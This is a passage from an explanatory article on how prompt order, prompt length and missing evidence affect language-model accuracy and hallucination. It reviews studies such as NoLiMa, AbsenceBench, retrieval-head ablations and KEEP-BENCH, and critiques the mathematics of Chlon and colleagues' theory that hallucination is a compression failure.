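Jiang and Zhai also varied how much GPT-5.4 reasoned. With no reasoning, it answered 77.1 percent of the original questions correctly. At high effort, it scored 99.9 percent on the originals and 99.4 percent on versions that were both reshuffled and reworded. But with 2,048 people, it scored 94.0 percent on the originals and 65.0 percent on the changed versions, so extended reasoning did not remove the problem entirely.

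An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, was more sensitive to clue order. When *RiddleBench* (2025) shuffled the clues in its puzzles, the model's accuracy fell from 42.5 to 35.8 percent on family relationships and from 17.7 to 14.0 percent on seating plans, though it was already struggling with both before the shuffle. None of these studies repeats the comparison between proof order and random order on a leading 2026 reasoning model.

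A model can give the same answer however a problem's rules are ordered and still represent the orders differently. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 16 small models on problems with shuffled rules. The more accurate models had more distinct internal representations of the orders. The correlation weakened on harder problems after Tao controlled for model size, and it does not show that representing order improves reasoning.

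### Instructions out of sequence

Instructions pose a different problem because their order is often part of the task. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026) tested six open models on lists of rephrased *Jeopardy!* questions, which they had to answer either from top to bottom or by jumping around the list. Jumping cut accuracy by up to 72 percent. Between a third and 60 percent of the failures came from breaking the sequence rather than from not knowing the answer.

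In a second round, with up to 300 questions per prompt, more structured prompts raised the share of steps that the models attempted from about 21 to 90 percent, but accuracy rose only from about 2 to 22 percent. Even when a prompt stops a model from skipping steps, the model may still get most of them wrong. Jumping also requires the model to keep track of its place, so the experiment measures more than the effect of reordering the same instructions.

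The order in which a prompt tells the model to write its answer also matters. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a prompt designed to encourage reasoning stopped working when other instructions asked for the conclusion first. This is unsurprising given the causal mask, because a conclusion cannot draw on reasoning the model has not yet written.

### Arranging a long prompt

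For a model that answers without reasoning, the best-supported order is documents first, then the question and any options. If a template fixes the question at the top, repeating the options below the documents adds little text and has worked well in small models. The evidence for repeating only the question is weaker. Sending the whole prompt twice makes most sense when the prompt is short and reasoning is turned off.

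A prompt should list facts and rules in the order the solution needs them, and instructions in the order the model should carry them out. This has no drawback, though a strong reasoning model may gain little from it. A request for reasoning should ask for the conclusion last.

Which document should come first depends much more on the model, because some models use the first passage best and others the last. Anyone who relies on one model for a particular task can run a few dozen typical questions in both orders, with the reasoning setting they plan to use. A sample this small will miss a difference of 2 points, but it can reveal one as large as the 25 points on RACE-M.

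## From a missed detail to an invented answer

A model can leave a detail out of its answer even when the prompt is well ordered. The length of the prompt, the wording of the detail and the surrounding text also affect whether the model uses it. A model that misses the detail can invent an answer, copy one from elsewhere in the prompt, answer only in part, or abstain.

### Extra length without extra content

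*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the evidence. The researchers put the information needed for a short problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to about 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word.

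At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as in short prompts, but its accuracy on the problems fell by about 24 points. Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the damage without removing it. The researchers then masked the filler, so that the network could not draw on it at all:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
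|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School math | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Coding | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The masked prompts changed only the distance between the evidence and the question, so the network had no extra content to compress and no distracting text. Du and colleagues relate the drop in performance to earlier work that attributed such drops to uneven training across positions.

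Distance explains only part of the drop in accuracy. When the blank spaces came first, followed by the evidence and then the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Both models use rotary encoding, in which attention depends on how far apart two tokens are, so shifting the evidence and question together should make no difference. The models could attend to the spaces in this test, so the spaces probably took some of the attention.

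"Perfect retrieval" in the paper's title means that a model can recite the evidence on request. The researchers tested this separately from problem solving, so a model that recited the evidence may still have missed it while solving the problem.

Commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school math and about 3 on coding, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the math.

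In one of the paper's examples, the model abstains. The prompt sets *x*₁ to 100 and *x*₂ equal to *x*₁, and the question, which comes after 25,000 spaces, is the value of *x*₂ + 46. The model worked out that *x*₂ is 100, but then replied that it did not have the value of *x*₂ and could not answer.

A simple remedy is to have the model recite the evidence, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school math from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. But any detail the recitation leaves out will also be missing from the new prompt.

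### Evidence that shares few words with the question

A common test of long prompts hides one sentence, the "needle", in a lot of unrelated text and has the model answer a question about it. The question often repeats words from the needle, which makes the sentence easier to find. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this overlap. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, but the needle mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

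At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored at most half as well as on short prompts. GPT-4o, one of the exceptions, still fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that attention is less likely to locate the right passage in a long text when that passage shares no words with the question.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two small models both on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering task from a benchmark called RULER:

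| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER questions | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER questions | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

At the same lengths, both models kept most of their accuracy on the RULER questions but lost more than half on NoLiMa. The tests also differ in other ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap. The paper's method, which adjusts the positional encoding according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1 percent.

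NoLiMa also tests general knowledge, since a model that has never stored the location of the Kiasma museum will fail at any length. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, point out that 72.4 percent of its pairs of questions and needles depend on such knowledge. Their 2025 report comes from Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable. It did publish the code for its experiments. (Zhang and colleagues' similarly named Context Rot Evaluation is a different test.)

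Hong and colleagues tested 18 models with needles worded anywhere from much like the question to quite differently. On short prompts, most models did well even when the wording differed. As the prompts grew, accuracy fell faster for needles that were less similar to the question. Moving the needle among 11 positions made no notable difference.

The surrounding text also affected accuracy. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the researchers added distractors such as advice from a college professor or a high school classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. *UNREAL* (2026) found a similar effect on NoLiMa. With the right passage always present, distractors chosen by a search step lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew as more distractors were added.

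All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the filler into random order. The researchers had expected the needle to stand out more in a coherent essay, and they do not know why the opposite happened.

### Noticing what is absent

To decide whether to abstain, a model has to recognize when the prompt lacks something. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple version of this skill. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, and the average prompt had only 5,000 tokens. A short conventional program could solve the task perfectly.

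They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its listed lines that really were missing. A model therefore can't get a perfect score by listing the whole document.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning, had the best average score, 71.2 percent. It scored 95.4 percent on numbers and 87.3 on poems, but 30.9 on code. For comparison, the researchers added lines from the Harry Potter books to poems and code and asked three models to find them. All three scored about 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86 on code, so comparing long texts was not the main difficulty.

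Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention. An added line has tokens, and therefore keys that later tokens can match. A deleted line leaves no position in the copy to attend to. To test this idea, they put the words "missing line" in each gap:

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

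The improvement fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the markers also show the model where to look and how many lines to find. Even with markers, the models had to match each gap to the original, and they made many mistakes.

Prompt order mattered here too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1 percent when the instructions came after the two documents, even though ordinary questions usually work better after the text. The instructions may need to come first so that the model can compare the documents as it processes the second one.

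Fu and colleagues speculate that hallucinations and oversights may both come from difficulty recognizing what is missing. Their experiment does not test that. In it, the model can look for missing lines by checking the complete original, but a model that lacks the evidence for an answer usually has no list of what the prompt should contain.

### Do these weaknesses remain in newer models?

None of these four studies covers the leading models of late 2026. The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed the original 14 models in June 2026, with a top score of 71.2 percent. The low NoLiMa scores published in November 2026 come from small models of older generations. The test is still hard for such models, but these scores don't show whether the largest models have solved it.

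*MGAL* tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of up to 128,000 tokens. The models did well when the answer was a word or phrase, but less well on longer units of text. Their writing was often fluent but drifted from the source and included unsupported claims. One task was to fill in a paragraph that the researchers had removed from a report, which encourages some invention.

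In the newest relevant result, from *VELD-QA*, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost only a few points when they had to find the evidence among three pages. This is encouraging for short prompts with clearly relevant pages, but it doesn't show how such models handle indirect wording in a very long prompt.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

Hong and colleagues report that, given the same distractors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to abstain when uncertain, while GPT models had the highest hallucination rates and often gave confident wrong answers. This is good evidence that missing a detail does not force a model to guess. We would also expect this difference if training and scoring affect how willing models are to guess.

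Many of the wrong answers, such as advice from a high school classmate, were copied from real text in the prompt but attached to the wrong question, so they were not inventions in the ordinary sense. Two of the four distractors appeared especially often in the wrong answers. Similarly, wrong answers in Context Rot Evaluation matched the solutions to other problems.

Abstaining can also be a mistake. Hong and colleagues gave models 306 questions about past conversations, with either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was largest for Claude models, mainly because they abstained more often with the full history. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained, wrongly saying that the history did not provide the dates.

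Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the choice between answering and abstaining more systematically in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, since the context may be wrong. When they used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition, its labels matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples.

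The researchers then asked models questions from three datasets and sorted the responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. Adding documents made the models abstain less:

| Model | Abstentions without documents | Abstentions with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of the fall in abstentions is desirable, because the documents let a model answer questions it could not answer before. But when the documents were insufficient, all the models gave wrong answers in many cases instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any related text may increase a model's confidence.

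The models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, usually more often than they abstained. Some of these errors came from failing to combine facts from different passages. Others arose because the document differed from the dataset's official answer, so a response that followed its source could still count as a hallucination.

The comparison between sufficient and insufficient context is also not a controlled experiment. The researchers sorted existing questions into two groups instead of removing evidence from the same question, so the questions with insufficient documents may simply be harder.

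Models still correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions with insufficient context, so refusing all such questions would lose many correct answers. Some needed only a yes or no, and for others the model's weights contained the missing fact. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models did answer, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2 to 10 percent. Fine-tuning models on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less reliable, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

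Documents that contain a false answer pose a different problem. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and instructed small models to abstain in such cases. The instructions did not work. The task is hard because a model can detect the change only if it learned the right answer in training or picks up something odd in the passage.

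### Disabling the heads that copy from the prompt

The most direct evidence that a missed detail can lead to an invented answer comes from experiments on the network's internal components. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that copy information from the prompt into the answer. They are a different team from the one that analyzed position bias.

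The researchers hid a needle in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked about it. They counted a head as copying a token when the token it attended to most was in the needle and was also the token the model was generating. A head's retrieval score is

tokens of the needle that the head copied ÷ tokens in the needle.

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. After about 600 tests per model, only 3 to 6 percent of heads averaged more than 0.1. Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads. Versions of a model that had been trained further used largely the same heads.

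They then disabled the retrieval heads, starting with the strongest. In one test, the needle was a sentence about San Francisco, which gave having a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather as the city's top activity. With some of the heads disabled, the model mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all of them disabled, it recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, which is plausible but was not in the text. Disabling about 50 heads, roughly 5 percent of the total, lowered every model's score on these tests to below 50. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered scores much less.

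As Wu and colleagues disabled more heads, incomplete answers appeared first and inventions then became more common. Their explanation is that each head may copy only part of the needle, so the weaker heads can still recover some of it after the strongest are disabled.

Models also failed when no heads were disabled. In some cases the model copied the wrong passage, and its retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong place. When the model invented an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, the usual attention sink. This links inactive retrieval heads to invented answers in ordinary use, and the disabling experiments show that losing the heads can cause them.

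The effect extended beyond hidden sentences to question answering. The researchers had GPT-4 write questions and answers about recent news articles, whose contents Mistral 7B could not have learned in training. Disabling its retrieval heads lowered its scores by 9.2 and 23.1 percent, while disabling random heads had no significant effect. Disabling retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered directly from its weights, but much more when it reasoned step by step, because it then had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

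The experiments do not show that every missed detail leads to an invented answer. Wu and colleagues describe three kinds of error (incomplete, invented and copied from the wrong place), but have no category for cases where the model declines to answer. Their models also date from 2023 and early 2024. Asking for the best thing to do in a city encourages a model to suggest something even when the text contains no suggestion.

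*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that find relevant text and help the model rephrase it or reason about it. Those heads may matter more for questions like NoLiMa's, where the answer depends on a connection that the text does not state. Researchers still use the original score, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026).

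### Prompts that software shortens first

One possible remedy for errors caused by long prompts is context compression, in which a program or a second language model condenses the source text before the main model answers. This is separate from the compression of training data into weights, and it can remove a detail before the main model sees it.

Compressing a prompt can do more harm than good. In tests of Qwen2.5-7B on RULER questions, a compression tool called LLMLingua-2 lowered accuracy from 86.4 to 56.2 percent at 4,000 tokens. With the full text, the model still scored 71.4 percent at 64,000 tokens.

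*KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks the shortened text itself instead of the final answer, because a model may get the answer right from what it learned in training. In a small preliminary test, accuracy was more than 80 points lower when answers were based on unfaithful summaries than when they were based on faithful ones.

The benchmark has 4,102 cases, with source texts of about 3,100 tokens on average, and covers three situations:

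- A name in the question could refer to either of two people or things, and the summary has to keep the evidence about both.
- A fact holds only under a stated condition, and the summary has to keep the condition.
- The source discusses some points at length and others in a single sentence, and the summary has to include them all.

A summary passed only if it preserved every necessary item. GPT-5.2 judged the summaries and agreed with human annotators on 93 percent of a sample of decisions. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, passed in 66.8 percent of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed in 61.6 percent. Every tool built specifically for compression passed in fewer than 10 percent.

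Limited space caused part of the difficulty, since Gemma's summaries were around 20 times shorter than the sources. On questions with an ambiguous name, Gemma's pass rate rose from 33.3 to 71.4 percent when the researchers raised the sentence limit from half to twice the usual number. The weakest models gained little from the higher limit.

Man and colleagues also tested whether the order of the evidence mattered. They used 400 texts with two equally important chains of evidence and swapped the chains, so that each came first in some versions and second in others. The table shows how much more often a model preserved the first item of a chain when that chain came first:

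| Model | Chains next to each other | Half the text apart | At opposite ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10.6 points | +9.3 | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.5 | +4.8 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +3.8 | +2.5 | −1.3 |

Earlier evidence therefore had an advantage of 2.5 to 10.6 points in eight of the nine conditions, which gives some support to the idea that models lose later details. But moving both chains to the front, center or end of the text had no consistent effect, so a late detail seems to be at risk mainly when similar evidence comes before it. The three models are also fairly small.

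Larger models made narrower mistakes. Among 991 cases in which all four Gemma 4 models failed, the number of lost items changed with model size:

| Model | Lost exactly one item | Lost four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36.2% | 16.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.0% | 5.7% |

The larger models also failed less often overall, so this is an improvement, although a single omission is harder for a reader to notice.

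A model can make a false statement without guessing when a summary in its prompt omits a condition. Suppose a source says that a ferry runs only in summer, but the summary says only that it runs. A model that reads the summary and tells a January traveler to take the ferry has followed its prompt faithfully. Gemma 4 31B kept the necessary condition in 85.2 percent of the relevant cases, but GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 50.1 percent.

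### Which studies measure invention

Many of these experiments cannot show whether a missed detail led to an invention, because of what they count:

| Study | What it counts | Does it identify invented answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Right answers and exact recitations | No |
| Modarressi and colleagues | Right answers | No |
| Fu and colleagues | Missing lines found and lines wrongly listed | No |
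| Hong and colleagues | Right answers, with an analysis of some failures | Partly, but many wrong answers repeat distractors |
| Joren and colleagues | Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions | Partly, but every wrong answer counts as a hallucination |
| Wu and colleagues | Test scores, with descriptions of three kinds of error | Yes, but with no category for abstentions |
| Man and colleagues | Evidence missing from or distorted in a summary | No |

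The evidence that missing a detail leads models to invent answers is much narrower than the evidence that models miss details. Wu and colleagues show that blocking access to a detail can make a model invent an answer, but they don't show how often an ordinary model does so when it could have abstained. Joren and colleagues show that models often answer wrongly when they should abstain, but some of those answers come from errors in reasoning or copying rather than invention.

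## The theory that hallucination is a compression failure

In September 2025, Leon Chlon, Ahmed Karim and Maggie Chlon published a paper subtitled "Why Language Models Actually Hallucinate". UMA's news item is based on this paper.

The final version makes a narrower claim. *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2026), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers only yes-or-no outcomes that something other than the model can check, such as whether evidence supports a claim, whether a multiple-choice answer is right or whether a program passes its tests. According to the conference's lay summary, the goal is not to solve all hallucination in open-ended text. The results are therefore not a general benchmark of how often models invent facts.

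"Compression" in the title refers to code length, not to fitting facts into the weights, so a model compresses the right answer well if it gives that answer a high probability. A compression failure happens when the right answer starts with a low probability and the evidence does not supply enough information to raise it.

### Bayesian in expectation, not in realization

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior belief and updates it with each piece of evidence. For a coin with an unknown bias, one standard prior makes the predicted chance of heads

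(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

After seven heads in ten flips, the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or 0.667, whether the heads came first or last. The flips are exchangeable, so only the numbers of heads and tails matter.

The predictions also have the martingale property, meaning that the expected next prediction equals the current one. Another head would raise the prediction from 2/3 to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighted by the probabilities of a head (2/3) and a tail (1/3), these average 2/3. A reasoner without this property could predict which way its own belief was about to move.

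Language models often fail this test. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, examined whether models learn from the examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. The abstract of a workshop version, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reports violations of the martingale property in three experiments. But Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly update their predictions about biased coin flips in a Bayesian way, and that most deviations come from poor priors.

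Chlon and two sets of co-authors offer a way to reconcile such results. Training minimizes log-loss over a huge number of texts, and if those texts present similar facts in many orders, it minimizes the loss averaged over those orders. A model could then predict well on average but be wrong for a particular order. The title of a companion paper by Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, summarizes this idea.

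The slogan can mean two things, depending on what is averaged. If it is the extra log-loss for each order, the values are KL divergences, which are never negative and so cannot cancel out. An average close to zero then means that almost every order gives nearly the right prediction, so "not in realization" could apply to only a few orders. If it is the predictions themselves, their errors can cancel out. For example, when the right probability is 0.7, a model that gives 0.9 for one order and 0.5 for another is wrong both times but right on average.

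The ICML paper's optimality theorem relies on the second kind of averaging. It concerns a hypothetical network that runs the same model on many orders of the evidence and averages the outputs, and it assumes that such averages can match the correct probabilities. Chlon and colleagues do not claim that ordinary models contain such a network or that ordinary training would produce one. Because the network is hypothetical, the theorem does not prove that a chatbot is already Bayesian on average.

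### A limit on how much order can matter

The theory's main result about order limits how much predictions vary when the evidence in a prompt is reordered. Suppose a prompt contains *n* chunks of evidence, such as retrieved passages. Let *q*(π) be the probability of "yes" when the chunks are in order π, and let *q̄* be its average over all orders. The result limits the average distance between *q*(π) and *q̄*.

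It starts from an assumption about positional sensitivity. The log-odds of a probability *q* are ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and the paper assumes that

log-odds of *q*(π) = *a* + Σ *wᵢ* ψ(rank of chunk *i* in order π).

Here *a* is the part that does not depend on order. The nonnegative weights *wᵢ* measure how much each chunk matters and add up to 1. The function ψ measures the effect of each rank in the list. Moving from rank *r* to rank *r* + 1 can change ψ by at most *C*/*r*, where *C* is a constant. A move from first to second place can therefore change it by up to *C*, and a move from tenth to eleventh by up to *C*/10.

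The proof then has five steps:

1. The average distance between a prediction and the mean is no larger than the average distance between the predictions for two random orders. (In the paper's own data, it was about 69 percent as large for 60 chunks.)
2. The curve that turns log-odds into a probability, called the logistic curve, has a slope of *q*(1 − *q*). The slope is steepest at *q* = 0.5, where it equals 1/4. Two probabilities therefore differ by at most a quarter of the difference in their log-odds. For example, raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731.
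3. In a random order, a chunk is equally likely to have any rank. Because the weights add up to 1, the average difference in log-odds is at most the average difference between ψ at two random ranks.
4. A move of *d* ranks changes ψ by at most *C*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*), which is *C* times a harmonic sum.
5. Harmonic sums grow like logarithms. For two random ranks in a long list, the average harmonic sum is about ln *n* − 0.92.

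Putting these together gives

average distance from *q̄* ≤ (*C*/4) × (ln *n* − 0.92), approximately.

The paper prints 1.5 instead of 0.92 because its last step drops Euler's constant, about 0.58. This does not affect the growth with *n*.

This is only an upper limit, and the actual variation can be zero. For example, if every chunk has the same weight, reordering them changes nothing because the values of ψ add up to the same total. The limit also stays the same if the sign of ψ is reversed, which turns a preference for the first chunk into a preference for the last one. So even if the assumption is correct, the result cannot show that models miss late details.

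### The logarithm comes from a loose step

The fourth step uses a very loose bound. Moving a chunk from rank 50 to rank 52 can change ψ by at most *C*(1/50 + 1/51), or about 0.04*C*. The proof uses a bound of 1.5*C* because it treats every move as if it started at the top of the list.

The exact sum is not hard to work out. The step between ranks *r* and *r* + 1 matters only if one of the two random ranks is at or above it in the list and the other is below it. The probability of that is 2*r*(*n* − *r*)/*n*². Multiplying by *C*/*r* and adding up all the steps gives *C*(1 − 1/*n*), so

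average distance from *q̄* ≤ (*C*/4) × (1 − 1/*n*).

| Chunks | Limit from the paper's method, with the exact average harmonic sum | Limit from the exact sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.194*C* | 0.167*C* |
| 10 | 0.418*C* | 0.225*C* |
| 60 | 0.812*C* | 0.246*C* |

Under the paper's own assumption, the average variation cannot exceed *C*/4, however many chunks there are. The logarithmic limit is still true, but it is a loose upper bound, and the assumption does not lead to logarithmic growth. Variation could still grow if *C* were larger for longer prompts, but nothing in the theorem implies that it is.

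The paper also covers other rates. If the effect of a move shrinks more slowly than 1/*r*, the limit grows as a power of *n*, and if it shrinks faster, the limit levels off. Chlon and colleagues say that if the logarithmic pattern fails, one of these other cases may apply, or the evidence may need to be divided or shuffled differently. The pattern is therefore a weak test of the theory, since almost any result would fit some version of it.

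### Why coin flips behave differently

The companion paper reaches the opposite conclusion about length. Its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so order should matter less as the evidence grows. Chlon and colleagues tested this on a commercial OpenAI model, using sequences of zeros and ones that work like coin flips.

The paper's main measure is how much the log-probability of one symbol changes when the model also gets the symbol just before it. The average change fell from 0.74 with 10 symbols to 0.26 with 50. This is weak evidence about order, because an ideal Bayesian's predictions would also change less as it got more evidence. With the prior in the coin example, the same measure for an ideal Bayesian would fall from about 0.11 to 0.02.

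A second test isolates the effect of order better, because it shuffled the same symbols and compared the predictions. The standard deviation of the predicted probability was about 0.10 for 20 symbols and 0.05 for 200. Order therefore mattered, but less in longer sequences.

The two papers can both be right, because they measure different things on different tasks. In a sequence of flips, each flip is one of many equally important pieces of evidence, and the effects of moving them tend to cancel. In a factual question, one chunk may contain the whole answer, so nothing offsets the effect of moving it.

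The companion paper attributes the variation across orders to positional encodings. Removing the encodings nearly eliminated it in small networks trained for the experiment. That result does not extend to chatbots, because the causal mask alone can give early tokens more influence in a network with two or more layers, as the four-token example showed.

### Three orders and one diagnosis

According to UMA, Leon Chlon suggested on Substack that a practical fix is to put the prompt in several orders and average the model's answers. In a made-up example of averaging, a patient's true probability of having appendicitis is 0.7, and a model gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 when the same facts about the patient come in three different orders.

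The cost of each prediction is its KL divergence from the truth:

| Prediction | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.028 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 |
| 0.3 | 0.339 |
| Average of the three costs | 0.130 |
| Cost of the averaged prediction, 0.567 | 0.038 |

Averaging the predictions before calculating the loss lowers it by 0.092 nats. This reduction comes from the shape of the loss curve, not from anything specific to medicine or language models. The curve bends upward, so the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. The reduction is zero only if all the predictions are the same.

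The averaged prediction still needs more bits to encode the answer than either 0.8 or 0.6 would have. Averaging is better than picking an order at random, but it can be worse than using an order known to work well. It also cannot correct an error that all the orders share. If the model had given 0.3 for every order, the average would also have been 0.3.

The number of orders needed depends on how precise the average has to be. The companion paper shows that the standard deviation of the average over *k* random orders falls in proportion to 1/√*k*, as it does for any average of independent samples. Averaging over 16 orders therefore reduces the standard deviation to a quarter of its value for a single order, but requires running the model 16 times.

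The size of the disagreement is also useful. The ICML paper derives an upper limit on it from the KL divergences between the individual predictions and their average, with no assumption about positions. In the appendicitis example, the limit is 0.21 and the actual average distance from the mean is 0.18. For a yes-or-no question, though, anyone who has the predictions can calculate the distance directly.

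UMA's item suggests that averaging over orders can reveal when a model's confidence is real. Agreement across orders rules out one source of false confidence, but it does not show that the answer is right. The ICML paper warns that combined predictions can be consistently wrong when the evidence is inadequate.

In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to models that judge which of several answers is the most factual. The order of the answers can change the verdict, so their method combines verdicts from several orders.

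### The origin of the late-detail claim

UMA's item attributes the claim about late details to the research team and mentions an example from medical diagnosis, in which a model goes wrong if the symptoms come late in the prompt. Chlon called this the "Extraction Pathway Problem".

A single example cannot show that late details are generally the ones at risk. A model trained mostly on medical notes that put the symptoms first might handle late symptoms badly because that order is unfamiliar. For the same reason, a model trained on notes that ended with the symptoms might do worse when they came at the start.

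The ICML paper does not support the general claim either. For its main experiment on order, it reports how much predictions varied but not which positions worked best. The lay summary says only that the truth of a claim should not depend on whether the relevant evidence comes first, last or in the middle. In experiments that do measure accuracy by position, the worst place for a detail has varied from model to model.

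### Sixteen orders of the same evidence

In Experiment 1, Chlon and colleagues used 3,059 yes-or-no questions with 3 to 60 chunks of evidence, each no longer than 48 tokens. The questions came from four existing collections, including one of claims to check against Wikipedia and one about obscure people and things, and from a fifth set with insufficient or outdated evidence. They gave every question to Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with the evidence in 16 orders and recorded the probabilities of yes and no.

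They then fitted a line to the average distance from the mean prediction, with ln *n* on the horizontal axis:

| | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.377 | 0.147 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.319 to 0.435 | 0.109 to 0.184 |
| Share of the variation that the line explains | 74% | 52% |
| Gain from averaging over orders | 0.104 nats | 0.0098 nats |

Both slopes are clearly above zero, so predictions varied more when there were more chunks. Part of this increase comes from the design, because longer lists gave chunks more room to move as well as containing more evidence. The researchers divided each list into six bands and shuffled the chunks only within each band. With six chunks or fewer, no chunk could move, so there was no variation to measure. If the bands are as equal as possible, seven chunks allow two orders, while with 60 chunks each one can move among ten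 places.

In a check with GPT-4.1-mini, variation still grew when the researchers shuffled the whole list, which suggests that the bands don't fully explain the growth. The line fitted slightly better than before, but its slope was 0.0049, compared with 0.0082 with bands, so the method of shuffling affects the result.

### A gain that could not have been negative

Jensen's inequality guarantees that the gain from averaging is never negative, for any model and any set of predictions. The gains that Chlon and colleagues present as support for the theory would therefore have appeared even if the predictions had been random numbers. The average gain was positive for 54 of the 58 list lengths, and at the other four the chunks could not move.

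The sizes of the gains are informative. For Qwen, averaging gave the scored answer about 11 percent more probability than a typical single order did, taking the geometric mean as typical. For Llama, it gave about 1 percent more.

These gains are increases in the probability of the answer the model preferred when the chunks were in their original order, not increases in accuracy. If that answer was wrong, a higher probability for it still counted as an improvement. The paper refers elsewhere to better accuracy and to gains on correct labels, but it gives no accuracy figures for this experiment. A more useful test would compare how often the averaged prediction and a single prediction are right.

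The researchers also looked for weights that would work better than a simple average, but the best ones reduced the log-loss by less than 0.0001 nats. This is unsurprising if the 16 orders are random draws, since there is little reason to trust one random order more than another.

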